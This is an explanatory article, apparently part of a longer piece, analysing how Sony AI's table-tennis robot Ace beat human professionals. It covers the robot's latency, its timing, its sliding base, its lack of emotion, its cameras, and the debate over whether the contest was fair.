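Ace's low latency matters most when something unexpected happens. Walia describes a rally in which the ball clipped the net and changed course. Ace adjusted its stroke, returned the ball and won the point. Sony AI puts Ace's total latency at less than a tenth of an elite player's, but that figure excludes the wait for the next image and the next decision.

Miu Hirano may have noticed the same advantage in ordinary rallies. She told Sony AI that whether she played to the side or the middle, it felt as if the robot was already waiting there. Ace can return to a good resting posture between shots, but it can't know where she will hit the ball, so her impression must come from how fast it responded and moved after she hit it.

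This explanation doesn't separate the short delay from the fast joints, and Sony AI improved both before Hirano's match.

### Hitting soon after the bounce

Ace hits the ball sooner after the bounce than people do. Sony AI says nobody programmed this timing and that it emerged during training. Dürr dislikes it and expects it to become more human as the robot tries more options.

Hitting the ball early also gives the opponent less time. If a ball leaves the table at 11.4 m/s and Ace hits it 0.1 seconds after the bounce instead of 0.2, Ace hits it about a metre closer to the net. This shortens the flight of a 12 m/s return by about 0.08 seconds. Counting the earlier hit, the opponent has almost 0.2 seconds less between strokes, which is about as long as the young players in Hülsdünker and colleagues' laboratory test took to start moving a finger.

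Ace gives up 0.1 seconds of its own time, enough for 20 camera images and three decisions by the policy. It also has less time to swing, which may be one reason its racket moved so slowly when it hit the ball. A person with a longer delay could hardly spare this time on a fast shot, so Ace's short delay probably makes the habit possible.

It is unclear whether hitting the ball early lost Ace more points than it won. Before the 2026 matches, Sony AI changed the training reward to favour waiting longer after the bounce. Ace did better, but it also had stronger motors and larger networks. Sony AI's *Dataset* gives the time of every shot and bounce in the April 2025 matches, so anyone can measure how early Ace hit the ball and compare the points it won with early and late hits.

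### A base that slides

A human player moving sideways has to shift their weight, take a step and regain their balance before hitting the ball. Ace does none of this because its base slides along two rails. Its arm is symmetrical, so it also never has to choose between forehand and backhand. Players often aim at the elbow of an opponent's playing arm because that choice is hardest there. Hirano's remark about the middle of the table suggests that this tactic doesn't work against Ace.

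Sony AI's engineers found that the robot returns balls less well when they come too close to its base, because the arm then has little room to move.

The base also limits where Ace can go. Ace can cover an area of 3.6 by 3.6 m, while Sony AI gives its opponents' area as 7 by 7 m, almost four times as large. Ace therefore can't retreat several metres to return a smash, as a person can. Hirano thought that male players with more power or better serves could break through its defence. The men Ace played in 2026 did much better than the women, which fits her explanation, but nobody has published an analysis of how they won their points.

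Zhang reports that balls landing close to the net are among the hardest for humanoid robots, because a robot that stretches too far may hit the table or fall over. Ace has a sliding base, so it doesn't have to balance, and the beam on the base lets the racket reach the net.

### No face to read

Mayuka Taira, the professional who lost to Ace in December 2025, said its strengths were that it was very hard to predict and showed no emotion. She said she couldn't sense which shots it disliked because it had no reactions to read (comments provided by Sony AI, quoted by Dunham).

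Hirano told Sony AI that, against a person, she uses one serve to make the opponent expect another like it, then serves somewhere else. She attacks more when she is ahead, to discourage her opponent further, and plays her usual game when she is behind, hoping that an opponent eager to win will get flustered. None of this worked against the robot, which she said "just resets" after a mistake.

Ace's lack of a face is a non-human attribute, but Hirano also said she couldn't predict its shots because it stopped before hitting the ball. She said strong human players do this too, so a person could have the same advantage.

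The software also makes Ace harder to predict. According to Sony AI, Ace can choose a different skill for each shot. People can vary their shots too, but they are poor at choosing at random. Taira and Hirano were both playing Ace for the first time, so some of their difficulty may have come from facing an unfamiliar opponent.

Takenaka's win suggests that a player can discover what Ace struggles with even though it has no facial expressions to read. Ace's returns showed that the knuckle serve worked. Unlike Taira, Takenaka had played Ace before the December 2025 matches.

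Ace can't read faces either. A person can change tactics when an opponent looks tired or discouraged, but Ace's policy has no data on the opponent. Dürr told Dunham that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, and that Sony AI is still working on this.

### No nerves or fatigue

The policy's inputs don't include the score, so pressure can't affect its strokes. This probably wasn't a large advantage, because Ace didn't do especially well in close games, where people are most likely to be nervous. In 2026, it won 37 of its 53 games against professionals but only four of the ten decided by one or two points. Ten games are too few to rule out a small effect, and experienced professionals may be less nervous than other players.

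There is even less evidence that fatigue mattered. The two professionals who played in April 2025 trained in five-hour sessions six times a week, so a few short matches shouldn't have tired them much. In 2026, most players won a larger share of the points in later matches than in their first match of the day, which is the opposite of what fatigue would cause.

Consistency may matter more than endurance. Hirano said the robot made no mistakes in steady rallies. The technology site Techlicious reports that Ace's rallies lasted 5 shots on average, compared with 3.9 when people played each other, and concludes that Ace keeps returning the ball until the opponent makes a mistake.

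Longer rallies don't prove that Ace is more reliable than a person. Its opponents hit about half of the shots, and they may have made fewer mistakes because Ace hit the ball less hard. To test whether Ace is more reliable, Sony AI would have to compare how often Ace and a person return equally difficult shots.

### Other robots with some of the same advantages

Google DeepMind's 2024 robot, like Ace, had no face, no nerves and a sliding base, but it played at amateur level. Alvy's *Un proyecto para construir un robot que juegue al tenis de mesa* identifies it as an ABB IRB 1100, an industrial arm, on rails. *Robot Server* reports that it beat all seven beginners it played but lost every match against the most advanced players. These three non-human attributes are therefore not enough to beat good players.

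DeepMind's robot also had information that Ace's rally policy lacks. Its controller chose from a library of skills, such as forehand topspin and backhand targeting. According to *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, the controller considered the robot's strengths and weaknesses and the opponent's abilities. *Robot Server* adds that the robot's data included the speed of the opponent's racket. Ace's policy didn't have these data, so they can't explain why Ace reached a higher level.

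At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, twelve teams competed at table tennis, all using the same full-size humanoid robot. According to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), the robots had no cameras of their own and depended on ten motion-capture cameras, eight overhead and two near the net. A joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong 2–0 in the final.

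| | Ace, April 2025 | DeepMind's robot, 2024 | Humanoids, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Custom arm on a sliding base | Industrial arm on rails | Full-size humanoid with legs |
| Data on the ball | Fifteen positions and fifteen spin estimates | Position and velocity over the last 0.14 seconds, and whether it had topspin or backspin | Measurements from ten motion-capture cameras |
| Data on the opponent's racket | Only for choosing shots, in three games | Speed, for choosing a skill | Not reported |
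| Opponents | Elite players and professionals | Beginners to advanced players | Other humanoids |

The humanoids used ten cameras to locate the ball, one more than Ace. Their matches against one another don't show how they would do against people, but other reports suggest that humanoids still play much more slowly than Ace. People's Daily Online's *中国の人型ロボット、卓球の完全自律対戦を実現* (June 2026) describes AgiBot's Expedition A3 as the first full-size humanoid on two legs to play table tennis autonomously, and puts the ball's speed in its match at about 5 m/s. At that speed, the ball takes more than half a second to travel the length of the table. The same model exchanged shots with the Olympic champion Ding Ning at the opening of the Games, in a demonstration rather than a match.

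Because the teams used the same body and cameras, differences in their results came mainly from software and chance. The Games can therefore help compare control methods, but they can't show how much a robot gains from outside cameras or loses by having legs. To measure those effects, the organizers would have to run the same software with cameras mounted on the robot, or on a robot with a sliding base instead of legs.

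Comparing Ace with DeepMind's robot can't show which difference made Ace better, because almost everything differs between them. Ace has a faster arm and more cameras, it measures the ball's spin, and it trained differently and on stronger players' shots. The comparison can still show that an attribute both robots share isn't enough for expert play.

### Was the contest equal?

John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, told the Associated Press that he didn't want to belittle Ace, but he said Sony had gone at the task "mob-handed" and used "sledgehammer techniques". Fortune reports that he thought the robot's vision and motion detection left a person with two eyes little chance. *AI breakthrough* (Müller, 2026) notes that some users made a similar complaint and also objected that Ace doesn't have a human shape.

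Ace was a large project. It took more than five years, and Sony AI names 29 people in its featured team. Sony AI's staff also give the equipment much of the credit. Peter Stone, its chief scientist, told Sony AI that no earlier project had such a good robot or such good tracking. Dürr said that earlier projects had often used high-quality cameras and off-the-shelf robots but had done little to optimize the perception or the hardware.

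Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, defended the company in the same Fortune article, saying it would be easy to build a superhuman machine that sucked in the ball and shot it out too fast for anyone to return. Sony AI instead kept Ace's speed and reach comparable to those of an athlete who trains at least 20 hours a week, so that it had to win by playing the game.

The measurements support Spranger's claim about speed and reach. Ace hit the ball more softly than its opponents and covered less ground, so it didn't win by overpowering them. These limits probably weren't entirely deliberate, because one of its motors was close to its torque limit in 2025 and Sony AI installed stronger motors as soon as it could.

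Spranger's defence is weaker on tactics. He said the aim was to win through decision-making and tactics and, to some extent, skill. But Stone said that the *Nature* paper concentrated on skill, meaning the control of the joints and the stroke, and that tactics and strategy could still improve. So in April 2025 Ace won mostly through the quality of its strokes.

Spranger's argument also doesn't answer Billingsley's point about vision. A stronger reply is that Ace's cameras measure the ball but don't determine how to hit it, as the humanoids with ten cameras show. People can also see the opponent prepare the stroke, which is information that Ace's policy lacks. The two sides still aren't equal, because Ace measures spin that people have to infer. Nobody has tested how well Ace would play with two cameras at head height.

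Ace had better information about the ball and responded faster, while its opponents hit harder, covered more ground and could anticipate shots. There is no agreed way to weigh these advantages against each other, so the results can't show whether Ace is better or worse than a person on equal terms.

### Was the engineering problem solved?

If the engineering goal is a robot that can return an expert's shots under nearly normal rules, accurate cameras and a fast arm are part of the solution, and Ace doesn't need to see or move like a person. Ace met that goal well enough to beat elite players in 2025 and professionals in 2026, though not the strongest men.

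After watching one of Ace's shots, Kinjiro Nakamura, who played at the 1992 Olympics, said he hadn't thought it was possible, but that a person might be able to do it too. If he is right, the shot doesn't require a non-human body, though Ace may have needed one to discover it.

Billingsley's objection matters more for a robot that has to carry its own sensors. Spranger and Dürr both mention manufacturing as a possible use, and a factory can install cameras around a fixed workplace. Walia suggests that similar control methods could help robots in homes, in hospitals and on construction sites. Robots there would often have to work without a ring of calibrated cameras, and Ace's matches don't show how well its methods would work without one.
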